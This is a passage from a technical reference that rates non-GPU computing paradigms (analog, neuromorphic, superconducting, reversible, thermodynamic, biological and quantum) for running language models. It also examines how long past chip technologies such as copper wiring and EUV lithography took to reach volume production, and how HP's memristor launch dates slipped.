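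This reference rates analog in-memory computing at TRL 5 and MRL 5 for large language models in data centres. Hermes, an integrated chip with converters, has run realistic networks, but no published system has held a large language model in analog memory. The manufacturing score is 5 because chipmakers already know how to add phase-change memory to CMOS wafers. EnCharge's approach may deserve a higher manufacturing score, though success in laptops would not show that it can supply the memory a frontier model needs. Hermes is a research chip, so it has no launch date to correct for likely delays.

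### Neuromorphic computing

Builders of neuromorphic hardware can make large systems, but they have few competitive models to run on them. Intel's Hala Point, built from Loihi 2 chips, has room for about 128 billion connections between its artificial neurons. That is more than the number of weights in the larger Llama model that Lumai used, although the two numbers are not equivalent.

Intel announced in 2024 that Hala Point exceeded 15 TOPS/W on conventional neural networks. That is higher than the figure for any chip in the table, but Intel measured it on a synthetic network that suited the hardware. Engineers had removed nine-tenths of the connections, only about a tenth of the neurons were active at a time, and the input was random noise. Hala Point saves energy by skipping missing connections and inactive neurons. Most language models have fewer of both, so it would probably save much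 less energy on them.

In 2025, researchers ran a better test for AI by adapting a language model with 370 million weights to Loihi 2. The model avoids most matrix multiplications by restricting its weights to −1, 0 and 1. In preliminary results, it produced up to three times as many tokens per second as a transformer, the standard type of language model, running on a small GPU made for edge devices, and used about half the energy. Part of this advantage may come from the different model, and a small GPU is a much weaker baseline than a B200 serving many users together.

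IBM ran its 3-billion-weight language model on 16 NorthPole cards and reported less than a millisecond per token, which is very fast for a single user. NorthPole keeps all of the weights in memory on its chips, so it avoids the slow trips to separate memory that limit GPUs in decode. The result is good evidence for putting memory beside computation, but weak evidence for spiking hardware, because NorthPole is digital and doesn't use spikes. At the same ratio of cards to weights, a 70-billion-weight model would need about 370 cards.

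SpiNNaker2, designed in Dresden and Manchester, is also more conventional than its purpose suggests. Each chip has 152 small processor cores of the kind found in phones, and circuits that speed up neural networks, so it can run both spiking and ordinary networks. Because the cores' arithmetic is ordinary digital logic, any gain has to come mainly from how they communicate and when they switch off.

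*Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi et al., *Nature*, 2025) reviews the prospects for larger systems, including architectures and applications that could benefit from more neurons and the shared tools the field would need. Its emphasis on applications is well placed, because doubling the size of Hala Point would do little for frontier AI unless someone also trained a spiking model that could compete with a transformer of the same cost.

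This reference rates spiking hardware for large language models at TRL 5 and MRL 5. Loihi 2 has run a real language model, but not one that a data-centre customer would choose. The chips are ordinary CMOS, so a factory could make them more easily than the MRL suggests. The MRL stays at 5 because MRL 6 requires TRL 6, and there is no convincing prototype. NorthPole would reach TRL 6 if rated as a digital accelerator. Intel provides Loihi 2 and Hala Point to research partners. A spiking model that matched a transformer with several billion weights would be more useful to a forecaster than a launch date for a successor.

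## Readiness of superconducting, thermodynamic, quantum and biological computing

None of the other alternatives has run a language model that a customer would want to use. The TRLs below are this reference's own judgments and apply only to language models in data centres. The same hardware can have a much higher TRL for another use.

### Superconducting logic

Superconducting logic uses Josephson junctions, which are pairs of superconductors separated by a thin barrier. A junction can switch within picoseconds, sending out a tiny magnetic pulse, and the presence or absence of a pulse represents a 1 or a 0. Working processors are small, and one of the most complex so far, a 4-bit processor from Yokohama National University, has about 20,000 junctions.

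Engineers at imec are trying to fit far more devices on a chip. *Scaling NbTiN-based ac-powered Josephson digital to 400Mdevices/cm2* (Herr, Herr and colleagues, 2023) describes a manufacturing process with 16 superconducting layers and 400 million devices per square centimetre. Electronics For You's *Superconducting Circuits Reach Record Density* reports that imec's 2026 circuit has three metal layers and 3.8 million junctions per square centimetre, about 1% of that density. ETN's *Suprajohtava piiri voi ratkaista CMOSin teho-ongelman*, a Finnish report on the same work, calls 3.8 million a design density, so imec may not have run a circuit with millions of working junctions. Nvidia's B200 has roughly 13 billion transistors per square centimetre, over 3,000 times the density of imec's 2026 circuit. Superconducting circuits switch faster, but that makes up for only part of the difference.

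Manufacturing is more encouraging. The new wires are 30 nanometres wide, about a tenth of the width that older niobium processes allow, and imec makes them on standard 300-millimetre wafers. Progress has been steady but slow. A timeline in imec's slides (Superconductivity News Forum, 2026) starts in 2022 and reaches a third metal layer in 2025.

Memory is a bigger problem than logic in superconducting computing. A superconducting memory cell stores a bit as the direction of a current circulating in a loop, and the loop has traditionally needed a large area to hold its magnetic field. Pravda.ru's *В 1000 раз меньше энергии*, a secondary account, describes an MIT design that relies on the inertia of the moving electrons instead, so the loop can be smaller. The design stores 2.6 megabits per square centimetre, while older designs stored less than one. At that density, a model with 70 billion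 4-bit weights would cover about 11 square metres, or about 150 whole wafers. A single B200 can hold several copies of the model. Designers could keep the weights in ordinary memory outside the coldest part of the machine, but they would then have to move data in and out, which is already the main bottleneck in decode.

Cooling takes back much of the energy saving. The least work needed to remove one joule of heat is

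(T_room − T_cold) / T_cold

which is about 74 joules for a chip at 4 kelvin in a room at 300. Real refrigerators need several times more. If a refrigerator uses 300 joules, the cold circuits must use 300 times less energy than CMOS just to break even. ETN reports that imec expects superconducting circuits to be up to 100 times as energy-efficient as CMOS. If that figure includes cooling, the circuits themselves would have to use 30,000 times less energy.

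Snowcap Compute, an American start-up that launched in June 2025 with $23 million, says its platform will handle both AI inference and training. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company expected its first chip, which it described as "basic", by the end of 2026. Delivering that chip on time would be good evidence that Snowcap can make junctions in an existing factory, but weak evidence that it can run a large model.

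Another start-up, Great Sky, has already run neural networks on superconducting hardware, though its chip is analog, not digital. ExecutiveGov's *Brookhaven-Led Team Tests Superconducting AI Chip* (2026) reports that the chip classified anomalies and predicted disruptions in recorded data from a fusion reactor at a million samples a second. This is a real task, but ordinary programmable chips at particle colliders already run small networks within a microsecond. Great Sky announced a partnership with imec in December. It says it will demonstrate a network ten times larger in December 2026, while ExecutiveGov gives the date as early 2027.

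The first market for superconducting logic may be quantum computers, which already have to be kept cold. SEEQC, an American company, used superconducting logic to control a five-qubit processor at a few thousandths of a degree above absolute zero.

We rate superconducting computing at TRL 4. Small processors and neural networks work in the laboratory, but nobody has connected them to a memory large enough for a language model.

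### Reversible logic

An ordinary CMOS circuit stores energy when it charges a wire and turns it into heat when it discharges the wire. A reversible circuit charges the wire gradually and then returns most of the energy to the power supply. If the voltage rises over a time T that is much longer than RC, the loss is about

(RC/T) × CV²

where R is the resistance, C the capacitance and V the voltage. Taking ten times as long cuts the loss to a tenth. But each circuit then does about a tenth as much work per second, so the designer needs about ten times as many circuits for the same output.

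Vaire Computing, a British-American start-up, reported in 2025 that its first test chip had achieved a net recovery of energy. The company says the chip recovered at most about half of the energy an ordinary circuit would have lost. This is a useful proof of principle, because the resonator that returns the energy also wastes some, which could have cancelled the gain. But even recovering half would only double efficiency, and Vaire's long-term goal is a 4,000-fold improvement, which it expects to take 10 to 15 years.

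Reversible logic still lacks a resonator that can recover most of the energy from a large processor at a useful speed. Vaire told IEEE Spectrum in early 2025 that it planned a processor for AI inference in 2027. This reference rates reversible logic at TRL 3 because the test chip demonstrated the critical function but did not run a neural network. Reversible chips should be easier to manufacture than superconducting circuits because they use ordinary CMOS transistors.

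### Thermodynamic and probabilistic computing

Melanson and colleagues, in *Thermodynamic computing system for AI applications* (2025), give the clearest demonstration of a thermodynamic computer. The team, mostly from Normal Computing, connected eight electrical oscillators on a circuit board and used them to invert 8-by-8 matrices. They set the connections so that a pattern of voltages x had energy ½xᵀAx, where A was the matrix to invert. Noise then made the voltages fluctuate with probability

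p(x) ∝ exp(−xᵀAx / 2kT)

where kT is the strength of the noise. The covariance of this distribution, which measures how the voltages vary together, is kT × A⁻¹. Measuring the fluctuations and dividing by kT therefore gives the inverse of the matrix.

The drawback is that the error in a measured average falls only as one over the square root of the number of independent samples, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many samples. Image generation suits this hardware better because the user wants the samples themselves.

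In August 2025 Normal Computing announced that it had sent its first thermodynamic chip, CN101, for manufacture. It planned a successor for image-generating diffusion models in 2026 and another for video in 2027 or 2028.

Extropic, another American start-up, builds chips from probabilistic bits. The company's paper *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (2025) estimates that such hardware could match a GPU on a simple image benchmark with about 10,000 times less energy. The benchmark consists of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing, and the energy figure comes from a model of the hardware rather than a measurement of a complete system. GPUs are also poorly suited to such a small task. Extropic has shipped prototypes to a few partners and planned to follow them in 2026 with Z1, a chip with about 250,000 probabilistic bits.

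Both companies have published results only for small models or small matrices. This reference rates the technology at TRL 4. Further progress depends less on electronics than on finding a model that is as capable as a transformer and uses most of its computation for sampling. If researchers found one, the hardware could become relevant quickly, because both companies use CMOS.

### Biological computing

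The Australian company Cortical Labs has sold a biological computer called the CL1 since 2025 for about $35,000. It contains human neurons on a grid of electrodes, with pumps and filters that keep the neurons alive for up to six months. Software sends the neurons electrical pulses and records how they respond.

The best-known result comes from an earlier system. Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs reported in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (2022) that about 800,000 neurons improved at the video game Pong. Electrical pulses told the culture where the ball was, and its activity moved the paddle. The culture received a predictable pulse after a hit and a random one after a miss. Rallies became longer within minutes, but the play remained poor. In a later comparison, the cultures improved faster than standard learning algorithms that had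 played equally few games. This suggests that neurons need fewer examples, but not that they are faster or would be more accurate after unlimited practice.

GESDA lists a few other early results, including simple logic operations, and considers organoid intelligence the most uncertain of the four fields it assessed.

Language models require a way to set billions of connections to chosen values and copy them to another machine, which biological computers lack. Each cell culture must be trained separately, and its training is lost when it dies. This reference therefore rates biological computing at TRL 2 for language models, even though Cortical Labs already sells the CL1 as a research instrument. The company has given no date for data-centre AI that would change this rating.

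### How DARPA assesses quantum computers

Outsiders have examined quantum computing far more thoroughly than any other technology in this section. DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in 2024 to determine whether anyone can build a useful quantum computer by 2033, meaning one whose computational value exceeds its cost. A machine that solved a problem no other computer could solve would still fail this test if the answer was worth less than the machine cost.

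| Stage | What a company has to provide | Length | Maximum award | Companies on 8 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A plausible concept for a complete machine | Six months | $1 million | Google Quantum AI, Quandela |
| B | A development plan, its risks and the prototypes needed to reduce them | One year | $15 million | Nord Quantique, Photonic Inc., Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu |
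| C | Evidence, including hardware for government testers, that the machine can be built and will work | Through 2029 for IonQ | $300 million | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum |

DARPA (2025) chose the first entrants by having a team of quantum experts read abstracts and hear day-long presentations. In November 2025, DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) named 11 companies for Stage B, the second stage. According to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*, four of them moved on to Stage C in October 2026, joining Microsoft and PsiQuantum, which had entered through an earlier pilot programme. DARPA removes companies from the list when they are between contracts, so a company that disappears from it has not necessarily failed.

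DARPA thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033, because the companies face different obstacles. If the six in Stage C succeeded or failed independently, each would need only an 11% chance for there to be a 50% chance that at least one succeeds. But their chances are probably not independent. TechTarget's *DARPA quantum computing benchmark test seeks 'utility scale'* reports DARPA's working assumption that a useful machine will have to be very large and fault-tolerant, meaning that it corrects its own errors as it runs. If error correction at that scale turned out to be much harder than expected, most of the six would be in trouble together.

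The programme's strength is that it combines a fixed date with a test the companies did not choose, and DARPA is willing to conclude that nobody passes. Its value to forecasters is limited, though, because DARPA reports its findings to other parts of the US government and the public mostly learns only who has advanced. Some evaluators are also not completely separate from the industry. University of Maryland's *UMD ARLIS Researchers Awarded $34.8M Research Contract* (2026) describes a contract under which one group will both test machines independently and work with a quantum company to find uses for them.

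A similar programme for photonic chips could assess whether a complete server will produce tokens more cheaply than the GPUs on sale in a given year. Independent engineers could then test the converters, memory and packaging before anyone relied on a company's launch date.

Today's quantum processors have up to about a thousand physical qubits, though some arrays of atoms have more. According to Tom's Hardware's *Imec builds world's first High-NA EUV-fabricated quantum dot qubit device*, the missing step is manufacturing millions of reliable qubits, but better algorithms may reduce that number. IBM expects to deliver its first fault-tolerant system in 2029. It has begun linking processors in separate refrigerators, which take more than four days to cool, according to Live Science's *IBM's new 'quantum fridges' are nearly 200 times colder than deep space*.

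### Why a useful quantum computer would not train language models

Suppose that DARPA is right and a useful quantum computer exists by 2033. It would still be badly suited to language models.

One reason is that data is hard to load. In principle, 37 qubits have enough amplitudes (the numbers that describe a quantum state) to represent 70 billion weights, since 2³⁷ is about 137 billion. But setting arbitrary amplitudes takes a number of operations roughly proportional to the number of weights. Measuring the qubits then yields at most 37 bits and destroys the state, so the computer would have to load the weights again.

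*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) considers a future quantum computer with 10,000 error-corrected qubits, far beyond any current machine, and assumes that it could take in a gigabit of data per second. At that rate, loading 70 billion 16-bit weights once would take about 19 minutes. A B200 GPU reads them from its memory in less than a fiftieth of a second.

The other reason is speed. They estimated that the quantum computer would perform about 10,500 16-bit operations a second, compared with 195 trillion for a single GPU. If it did the arithmetic of a 10²⁵-operation training run in the ordinary way, it would take about 30 trillion years.

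Quantum algorithms are meant to avoid most of that arithmetic. Many proposed ones offer a quadratic speed-up, needing about √N steps where an ordinary computer needs N. The GPU is about 19 billion times faster per operation, so the quantum computer only catches up when √N reaches 19 billion. Reaching that point takes 20 days of computation if each step involves one arithmetic operation, or 56 years if each involves a thousand. Using more than one GPU makes the required time longer still. Hoefler and colleagues conclude that practical uses need larger speed-ups and small amounts of data. Simulating molecules fits that description, unlike training on trillions of words.

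*Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Junyu Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a serious counterargument. It describes a quantum training algorithm in which the number of operations grows very slowly with the size of the model. The algorithm only works if most of the model's weights are zero and training is stable in a particular mathematical sense. The number of operations also grows with the square of the number of training steps. A million steps would require at least a trillion operations, which would take about four months at 10 microseconds each, before counting the other factors that add operations. The result is a good reason to keep studying quantum training, but not to expect it soon after the first useful quantum computer.

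Quantum computers could still help AI indirectly, for instance by producing accurate chemical data for training scientific models. GPUs would do the training, so this would not meet any of the three yardsticks. This reference rates quantum computing at TRL 2 for language models and about TRL 4 for chemistry.

The table gives the earliest dated claim for each technology. Every date before 2030 comes only from the technology's builder, although DARPA's testers are now examining IBM's hardware.

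| Paradigm | TRL for language models | Missing step | Earliest dated claim | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting | 4 | Dense memory that works in the cold | A first, basic chip by the end of 2026 | Snowcap alone |
| Reversible | 3 | Efficient energy recovery in a large, fast processor | An AI inference processor in 2027 | Vaire alone |
| Thermodynamic and probabilistic | 4 | A sampling-based model as capable as a transformer | New chips for generative models in 2026 | Normal Computing and Extropic alone |
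| Biological | 2 | A way to set and copy what the neurons learn | Networks of organoids doing highly complex computations in 25 years | GESDA, from researchers in the field |
| Quantum | 2 | A training algorithm that overcomes slow loading and arithmetic | A fault-tolerant computer in 2029, but not for language models | IBM alone; DARPA separately expects a useful machine from someone by 2033 |

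## How long past chip technologies took to reach volume production

Past chip technologies provide a rough base rate for the time from first working demonstration to first product, which readiness levels do not give.

The result depends on what counts as a first demonstration. Here it means the first working device, wire or printed pattern with the technology's defining feature, even if manufacturers later changed the recipe. Proposals and patents do not count. The first product is the first chip a company sold to ordinary customers.

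Andricacos, who worked at IBM, reports in *Copper On-Chip Interconnections* that the company plated its first wafers with copper wiring around the end of 1989 and shipped products from June 1998. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns with light of a very short wavelength. Kinoshita (2005) says in *History of extreme ultraviolet lithography* that his team at the Japanese company NTT first printed a pattern this way in 1985. The first products came in 2019, according to VerWey (2024) in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*.

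The other dates need more judgement. High-k materials are insulators that leak less current than the silicon dioxide they replaced under a transistor's gate. Semiconductor Digest described working transistors with such insulators at a conference in 1999, and its *Look Now for Answers in the Next Decade* dates the first products with a high-k insulator and a metal gate to 2007. Research on strained silicon began around 1992, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Usage of strained silicon for high-speed transistors*, and *Look Now for Answers in the Next Decade* dates the first products to 2003. For 3D NAND, which stacks flash memory cells vertically, *Driving for More Moore on Computing Devices with Advanced Non-Volatile Memory Technology* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) dates the first stacked cells to 2001 and Samsung's product to 2014.

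| Technology | First demonstration | First product | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-k insulator with a metal gate | 1999 | 2007 | 8 |
| Copper wiring | 1989 | 1998 | 9 |
| Strained silicon | About 1992 | 2003 | About 11 |
| 3D NAND | 2001 | 2014 | 13 |
| EUV lithography | 1985 | 2019 | 34 |

The median lag to volume production is 11 years, and the range is 8 to 34. Changing the rule for measuring the lag can change a technology's result substantially. For example, the lag for 3D NAND would fall to 7 years if counted from 2007, when Toshiba introduced a cheaper way of building the stack.

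The table leaves out FinFETs because they have two plausible starting dates. Researchers at Hitachi built a transistor with a vertical fin in 1989, and a team at Berkeley built one closer to today's FinFETs in 1998. The first products came in 2011, so the lag is 22 or 13 years, and either figure would raise the median to 12. Gate-all-around transistors also have several precursors. High-bandwidth memory stacks memory chips and places them beside a processor, and silicon photonic transceivers convert between electrical signals and light. Both technologies combine several earlier inventions, so no single demonstration is an obvious starting point for either.

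### What fills the years

Copper carries current with about 40% less resistance than aluminium, so chip designers had wanted it for decades. But copper atoms spread into silicon and ruin transistors. IBM's *Copper interconnects* explains that even a few stray atoms could contaminate the tools in a factory that also made aluminium chips, which would cost millions of dollars. IBM had to line every copper wire with a barrier material. A start-up that wants a foundry to handle an unfamiliar material faces the same problem, because the foundry would be putting its other customers' chips at risk.

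A new material also has to be compatible with hundreds of other manufacturing steps, some of them hot or corrosive. Manufacturers made aluminium wires by covering the wafer with metal and etching away the excess, but no comparable method existed for copper. IBM instead cut grooves in the insulator, plated copper into them and polished off the surplus. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan notes that chipmakers had never used plating in this part of the factory, so equipment companies had to develop new machines and chemicals for it.

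IBM's project nearly failed in 1993–1994. Andricacos attributes this partly to the company's financial troubles and partly to the researchers' attempt to replace the insulator at the same time as the metal. The new insulator, a plastic called polyimide, was too soft. The project recovered after the researchers went back to silicon dioxide and changed only the metal. Intel had to replace both the insulator and the gate material when it adopted high-k insulators, because they did not work with the existing gate material. Photonic processors may face a similar difficulty, since a change to the laser, modulator or package can force changes to the others.

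**Reliability** takes time because a chip should last for years and nobody can wait that long to find out whether it will. Engineers speed up the ageing with heat. If a failure depends on atoms moving over an energy barrier E, the test runs faster than normal use by a factor of

exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

where k is Boltzmann's constant and the temperatures are in kelvin. IBM tested its wires at 295°C. If E is 0.9 electronvolts, a typical value for copper, and a wire normally runs at 100°C, the test is about 15,000 times faster than normal use. One hour then represents about 1.7 years. IBM also used a very high current, and half of the copper wires were still working after more than 100 times as long as it took half of the aluminium ones to fail.

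The formula is useful only if engineers know how the part will fail. High-k insulators broke down and trapped charge differently from silicon dioxide, according to IEEE's *Hi K Metal Gate*, so results from the old material did not apply to the new one. An analog memory cell can become useless without breaking, because its conductance drifts. Manufacturers would have to learn how heat changes the drift before they could promise customers five years of accurate results.

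**Yield** improves as engineers find and remove the causes of defects. If defects land at random on a wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre, a chip of area A has A × D defects on average. The chance that it has none is

Y = exp(−A × D)

A chip of 1 square centimetre has a yield of 90% at 0.1 defects per square centimetre and 37% at 1 defect per square centimetre. For a chip of 8 square centimetres, about the size of Nvidia's H100, the yields fall to 45% and 0.03%. A process that is good enough for small test chips can therefore be useless for a large accelerator.

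Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched than the formula predicts, and designers can add spare circuits to replace faulty ones. But an analog or photonic chip with no defects can still fail if its conductances or wavelengths are too far from their intended values.

Each attempt to improve yield has to be tested by running wafers through the factory. Semiconductor Engineering's *Why EUV Is So Difficult* gives a processing time of 1 to 1.5 days per patterned layer, and close to five months for a finished wafer at the 7-nanometre generation without EUV. If each round of changes removes 30% of the defects, going from 1 defect per square centimetre to 0.1 takes seven rounds. Run one after another, these would take almost three years. Manufacturers go faster by overlapping rounds and running test wafers through only a few steps, but a start-up that buys occasional runs from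 a foundry has much less opportunity to do so.

Chip designers also need time to prepare. They need a process design kit, which contains the rules and component models for a foundry's process. Lithography expert Chris Mack, cited in Semiconductor Engineering, estimates that laying out a chip takes two or three years. If the kit changes during that time, designers may have to redo some of their work. IBM released its design rules for copper and began designing chips while it was still developing the process, which saved time but risked wasting the designs.

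Packaging and test equipment can delay volume production of a chip that already works. Suppose a package contains six chips, as Lightmatter's does, and 90% of each type are good. If the company can test them only after assembly, 53% of the packages will work (0.9 to the sixth power), even if assembly never fails. Testing photonic chips before assembly, while they are still on the wafer, requires equipment that can send light in and measure it coming out, which electrical testers can't do.

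Large customers also prefer a second supplier in case the first fails, and one can take years to appear. Intel began selling chips with high-k insulators in 2007, but its rivals' first products followed only around 2010–2011. Copper was more widely available from the start, because IBM's foundry business offered it to other companies as soon as IBM shipped its own copper processors. A start-up with a secret process and one factory can't offer its customers a second supplier.

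Manufacturers shipped new technologies fairly soon after committing a particular generation of chips to them. According to *Mark Bohr story on strained silicon*, Intel committed to strained silicon by the middle of 2001 and shipped it in 2003. It committed to high-k insulators in late 2004, as IEEE Spectrum (2007) reported, and sold them three years later. Copper first shipped about four years after 1994, when IBM's factory gave the researchers a list of nine obstacles to overcome. These companies had their own factories and were improving products that already sold in the millions, so two to four years is probably close to the minimum for a new material.

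### EUV's long delay

Before EUV, the most advanced lithography machines used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so it can print much finer patterns, but it is very hard to direct and produce. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to guide it through a vacuum with mirrors, each of which reflects only about 70%. After ten reflections, less than 3% of the light is left. To produce the light, a laser has to hit 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, each of them twice.

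Few people believed in EUV lithography at first. Kinoshita recalls that when he presented his result in 1986, his audience seemed unwilling to believe he had made an image by bending X-rays. That year a US government reviewer rejected a similar proposal from AT&T, arguing that silicon chips would never need such small features. By 1990 AT&T had printed features of 50 nanometres, which showed that EUV could work.

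It took much longer to make EUV fast enough. In 1997 Intel and its partners committed $250 million to research at US national laboratories, aiming to have a machine ready for factories in 2004. They built a prototype, but its light was too weak. Kinoshita wrote in 2005 that sources produced about 10 watts and that printing 100 wafers an hour would take 115 watts. If speed were proportional to power, a machine with a 10-watt source would print about 9 wafers an hour. SemiAccurate's *EUV closer to commercialization* (2011) reported around 10 wafers an hour, compared with more than 200 for older machines, so customers had seen little improvement in six years.

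The forecast dates were repeatedly pushed later. Below, the late-1990s forecast is from Nanowerk (2014), and the figures for 2003 to 2006 are from SemiWiki's account of a speech by Wally Rhines, then head of the design-software company Mentor Graphics. The last forecast is from Semiconductor Engineering.

| When people made the forecast | Expected date | Predicted wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
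| Late 1990s | 2005–2006 | About 7 years | About 21 years |
| 2003 | 2009 | 6 years | 16 years |
| 2005 | 2011 | 6 years | 14 years |
| 2006 | 2013 | 7 years | 13 years |
| About 2016 | 2018–2019 | 2–3 years | 3 years |

In 2005, Kinoshita cited a roadmap that had EUV arriving in 2009, while Rhines gave 2011 as that year's forecast. But for about a decade, forecasts kept putting EUV six or seven years away, which should have made people suspicious of the next date. The forecast of about 2016 was much better, probably because less remained to be done. The best light sources were reaching 125 watts, half of the 250 that chipmakers wanted. In 2005, the gap had been more than a factor of eleven.

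EUV was also delayed because engineers found ways to print finer patterns with the old 193-nanometre light, by exposing a layer several times. This was slow and expensive. VerWey cites an estimate by ASML, the Dutch company that makes EUV machines, that a 7-nanometre chip needs 34 lithography steps with the old method and 9 with EUV. But the old method worked, so chipmakers could wait. GPUs could delay photonic and analog processors in the same way, by improving just enough each year that customers don't need to risk switching.

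Sceptics of EUV had good evidence for a long time. In 1997 a Sematech task force ranked it fourth among the possible successors to existing lithography. In 2005 a keynote speaker predicted that nobody would ever use it to print a wafer for profit. Nanowerk reported in April 2014 that the light sources were still at 10 to 15 watts, although two suppliers claimed more. Anyone who extended the trend from 2005 to 2014 could reasonably have concluded that EUV would never be fast enough, and would have been wrong within about two years.

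EUV survived because its customers needed it badly and could afford to keep funding it. Rival methods failed, and the existing one became more expensive with each generation. Intel kept funding EUV when chip sales collapsed in 2001. Canon and Nikon later gave up on it, but in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to put $6 billion into ASML. The price of a machine rose from a planned $15–20 million in 2001 to $120 million in 2010, and chipmakers still bought it because it let them keep making the same kind of product. GPU customers seem unlikely to support a photonic processor through 15 years of missed dates, since they can keep buying GPUs.

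Roadmap dates for new manufacturing methods sometimes slip less than this. In 2010 the ITRS moved its date for 3D flash memory from 2014 to 2015, as Semiconductor Digest reported, and Samsung's product arrived a year before the new date. Flash makers had been waiting for EUV to shrink their cells, but they could add memory without it by stacking the cells. Toshiba's 2007 design needed the same number of critical lithography steps however many layers it had.

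### A chip first shown in 2025

If a team first showed a new paradigm as an integrated chip in 2025, the median lag would put the first product in 2036, and the range of lags would put it between 2033 and 2059. There are several reasons not to use these dates as they stand.

An integrated chip is well past the first demonstration as the table defines it. Shen and colleagues had a working photonic chip by 2017, so the same median would put the first photonic product in 2028. The wait can also be counted from a test chip. Semiconductor Digest's *Intel unveils 45nm chip with high-k, metal gates* (2007) reports that Intel showed a memory test chip made with its new process in January 2006. Intel sold processors less than two years later. A research centre in New York State made the first EUV test chips in 2008, 11 years before the first products. Based on these two intervals, a test chip shown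 in 2025 would reach customers between 2027 and 2036, but the early date assumes a company with Intel's factories and existing customers.

Survivorship bias is a more serious problem, because all five technologies in the table succeeded. The median therefore describes how long success takes, not how likely it is. Technologies that never reached wide use, such as spintronic logic, have no lag to include. The sample also leaves out slow technologies that may yet succeed. The same table compiled in 2015 would have omitted EUV and shown a range of 8 to 13 years.

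Of the four lithography methods in Sematech's 1997 ranking, only EUV reached volume production. If a new computing paradigm had the same 25% chance of ever succeeding, and half of the successes took 11 years or less, the chance of a product by 2036 would be about 13%, compared with 50% if failures were ignored. The 25% is very uncertain because it comes from a single case in which the industry was probably going to adopt only one method. Several kinds of AI hardware could succeed together, or none might.

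The five technologies in the table were also easier to sell, because they improved ordinary digital chips and didn't require buyers to rewrite their software. Companies selling photonic or analog processors have to persuade customers to change how they run their models, which could delay adoption by years even after the factory is ready.

A design that uses an existing manufacturing process can skip much of the work. Spiking, reversible and thermodynamic chips made from ordinary CMOS transistors need no new contamination rules, and the foundry already knows its defect density and how its transistors age. If such a chip's architecture were ready today, the chip could be in production in about four years, after two or three years of layout, five months of manufacture and a round of corrections. But most of these paradigms still need a competitive model or a better circuit first.

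STMicroelectronics began work on silicon photonics about ten years ago, then shelved it because there was no market, according to IO+'s *AI is photonics' killer app. Can chipmakers keep up?* (2026). It returned to the technology three years ago and now makes chips for optical links in volume at its factory in France. A company designing a photonic processor could use some of the same manufacturing methods, but it would still have to develop the converters, the package and a way to keep thousands of analog components accurate. SMART Photonics, a Dutch foundry, expects the building for its next factory in 2027 and the first customer batches in 2028.

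Superconducting logic can skip the least development work because it needs new materials, new memory and refrigerated packaging. Imec's use of standard wafers helps, but getting a superconducting AI processor into volume production within 11 years would still be fast.

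## Case histories of memristors, Optane, spintronics and carbon nanotubes

All five technologies used to calculate the 11-year median eventually succeeded. The four below also attracted substantial money and talent, but none has filled the role its backers first intended. HP wanted memristors to replace flash memory and later DRAM, a computer's main working memory. Intel and Micron wanted Optane to fill the gap between flash and DRAM. Researchers hoped that spintronic devices would replace transistors and that carbon nanotubes would replace the silicon in them.

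### Memristors

Resistors, capacitors and inductors each link two of the four basic quantities in a circuit: voltage, current, charge and magnetic flux. In 1971 Leon Chua of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a fourth component, the memristor, should link charge and flux. Its resistance would depend on the current that had passed through it, so it could store data without power.

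According to MIT Technology Review's *Machine Dreams* (2015), Stan Williams's team at HP found a memristor by accident while trying to make switches from organic molecules placed between platinum electrodes. The switches worked erratically. After several years, Williams realised that the molecules were irrelevant and that the switching came from a layer of titanium that held them in place.

Strukov, Snider and Stewart (2008), in *The missing memristor found*, explained the effect with a simple model. Part of a thin film contains mobile charged defects and conducts well, while the rest conducts badly. A current moves the boundary between the two parts, so the resistance after a charge q has passed is roughly

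R_off × (1 − μ × R_on × q / D²)

where R_off and R_on are the film's highest and lowest resistance, μ is how easily the defects move and D is the film's thickness. Because of the D², the effect is a million times stronger in a film 10 nanometres thick than in one of 10 micrometres. That helps to explain why it took so long to find.

HP (2008) suggested that such memory might eventually replace DRAM, but gave no date. HP began giving dates after it found a manufacturer. Hynix (2010), a South Korean memory maker, announced that it would develop the technology with HP as a replacement for flash and perhaps a "universal storage medium". Silicon UK's *HP, Hynix To Manufacture Memristors* reported that HP was about three years from the market. In October 2011 Williams said the launch would come in the summer of 2013, and Mertens (2011), in *HP and Hynix to launch flash-replacement Memristor products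 in 2013*, added that HP would go after the DRAM market in 2014 or 2015. The later statements in the table come from Brown's (2012) interview with Williams in MIT Technology Review, *How Atomic Scale Devices Are Transforming Electronics*, and from Scientific American's *HPE Debuts Its Next-Gen Computer--Sans Much-Anticipated Memristors*.

| When | What HP expected | By when |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | Memristors on the market | About 2013 |
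| October 2011 | A replacement for flash on sale | Summer 2013 |
| 2012 | Something "technologically viable" | End of 2013 |
| April 2015 | The first prototype memory chips | Perhaps 2016 |
| 2017 | Tests of memristors in a research computer | The next few years |

As the date moved, the promise shrank from a product on sale to a prototype and then to a test. There were also early warnings. A 2011 EE Times article, reposted as OFweek's *取代NAND闪存,惠普和海力士拟于2013年推出忆阻器* (2011), quoted an HP spokesperson as saying the company had a goal for 2013 but no definitive product roadmap. eeNews Europe's *HP, Hynix delay memristor debut* treated Williams's 2012 statement as a delay. By 2015, Williams and HP's chief technology officer, Martin Fink, were saying people had misinterpreted the earlier remarks.

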